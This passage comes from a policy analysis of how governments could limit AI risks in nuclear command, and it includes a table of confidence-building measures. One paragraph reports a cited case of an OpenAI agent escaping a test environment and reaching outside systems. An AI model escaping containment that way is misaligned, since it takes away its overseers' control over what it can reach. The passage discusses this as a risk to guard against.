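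The proposed treaty would also need a definition of "reckless", which the text doesn't give. The participants knew that such terms were difficult, and Pugwash reports that they kept returning to what meaningful human control means. They met a year after a smaller assembly in Chicago, where about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts adopted the declaration published by the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025). Gryazin thinks the earlier declaration is more specific on human control and decision time. He thinks governments can begin with confidence-building measures now, since a treaty will take years.

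### What governments could agree to do

A narrow agenda and a wide one differ less once governments discuss particular measures. Most of the measures in the table adapt tools that nuclear diplomats already know.

| Measure | Who must act | Can outsiders check? | What a middle power can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published human-control policies | Each nuclear-armed state | They can read the policy but not see whether officers follow it | Propose a common reporting form; publish rules for warning equipment it hosts |
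| Shared terms | Nuclear-armed states and their allies | Yes, the text would be public | Host the drafting and supply engineers |
| Hotlines for AI incidents | Each pair of rivals | No, only the users know how well a line works | Offer a place for technical talks; set up lines with its own neighbours |
| Notices of exercises with autonomous systems | Every state that holds them | Largely, with satellites and radar | Announce its own exercises first and propose a threshold |
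| No interference with nuclear command systems | Every state with cyber forces | Rarely, and the victim may stay silent | Make the pledge itself; ask others to spare warning sites on its soil |
| Longer decision time | Nuclear-armed states | In part: some changes to forces are visible, launch plans are not | Raise it with its protector; host military talks on how to do it safely |
| Fail-safe reviews | Each nuclear-armed state | No, unless the state publishes a summary | Review equipment it shares with an ally and ask the ally to do the same |

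Notices of military exercises are the easiest to verify, and they address Pakistan's concern about conventional forces. European states already exchange them under the Vienna Document. Gryazin suggests that its members consider how to cover exercises with AI-enabled systems without asking anyone to disclose nuclear secrets. China, India and Pakistan don't belong to it, so Asian governments would need their own arrangement. South Korea or Japan could propose one, though China might suspect an American ally of trying to watch its forces.

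A promise not to interfere with command systems would be hard to enforce, because a spy who enters a network may look much like an attacker preparing to disable it. AI adds the risk that a program enters a network without orders. Gryazin cites an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and reached outside systems, though he stresses that this does not prove a language model could break into nuclear command. Still, a government that ordered no attack could have to explain what its software did, so the promise would work better alongside a hotline and a duty to report such accidents quickly.

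A government can carry out a fail-safe review without a foreign partner. It would test whether its safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised use still worked after it introduced AI, whether someone could corrupt the data, and whether staff could interrupt an automated process. It would repeat the review as the technology changed.

Longer decision time would reduce the danger from both kinds of AI, since it helps a leader whether a false alarm comes from warning software or from a stray drone. Middle powers also have less influence over this measure than over any other. To give its president ten more minutes, a nuclear-armed state that plans to fire its silo missiles before they are destroyed would have to accept the possible loss of those missiles, rely more on submarines, or change how it bases its forces. An ally could at least say privately that it would not regard a slower response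 as a weaker promise to defend it.

A host could put these measures into two texts. One would cover nuclear command, including the pledge, the terms and the rules on advice. The other would cover conventional operations near nuclear forces, including exercise notices and incident reports. Discussing both at the same meeting would answer Pakistan's complaint, and states could still adopt one without the other. If Russia or the United States blocked the conventional text, states could still adopt the pledge of human control.
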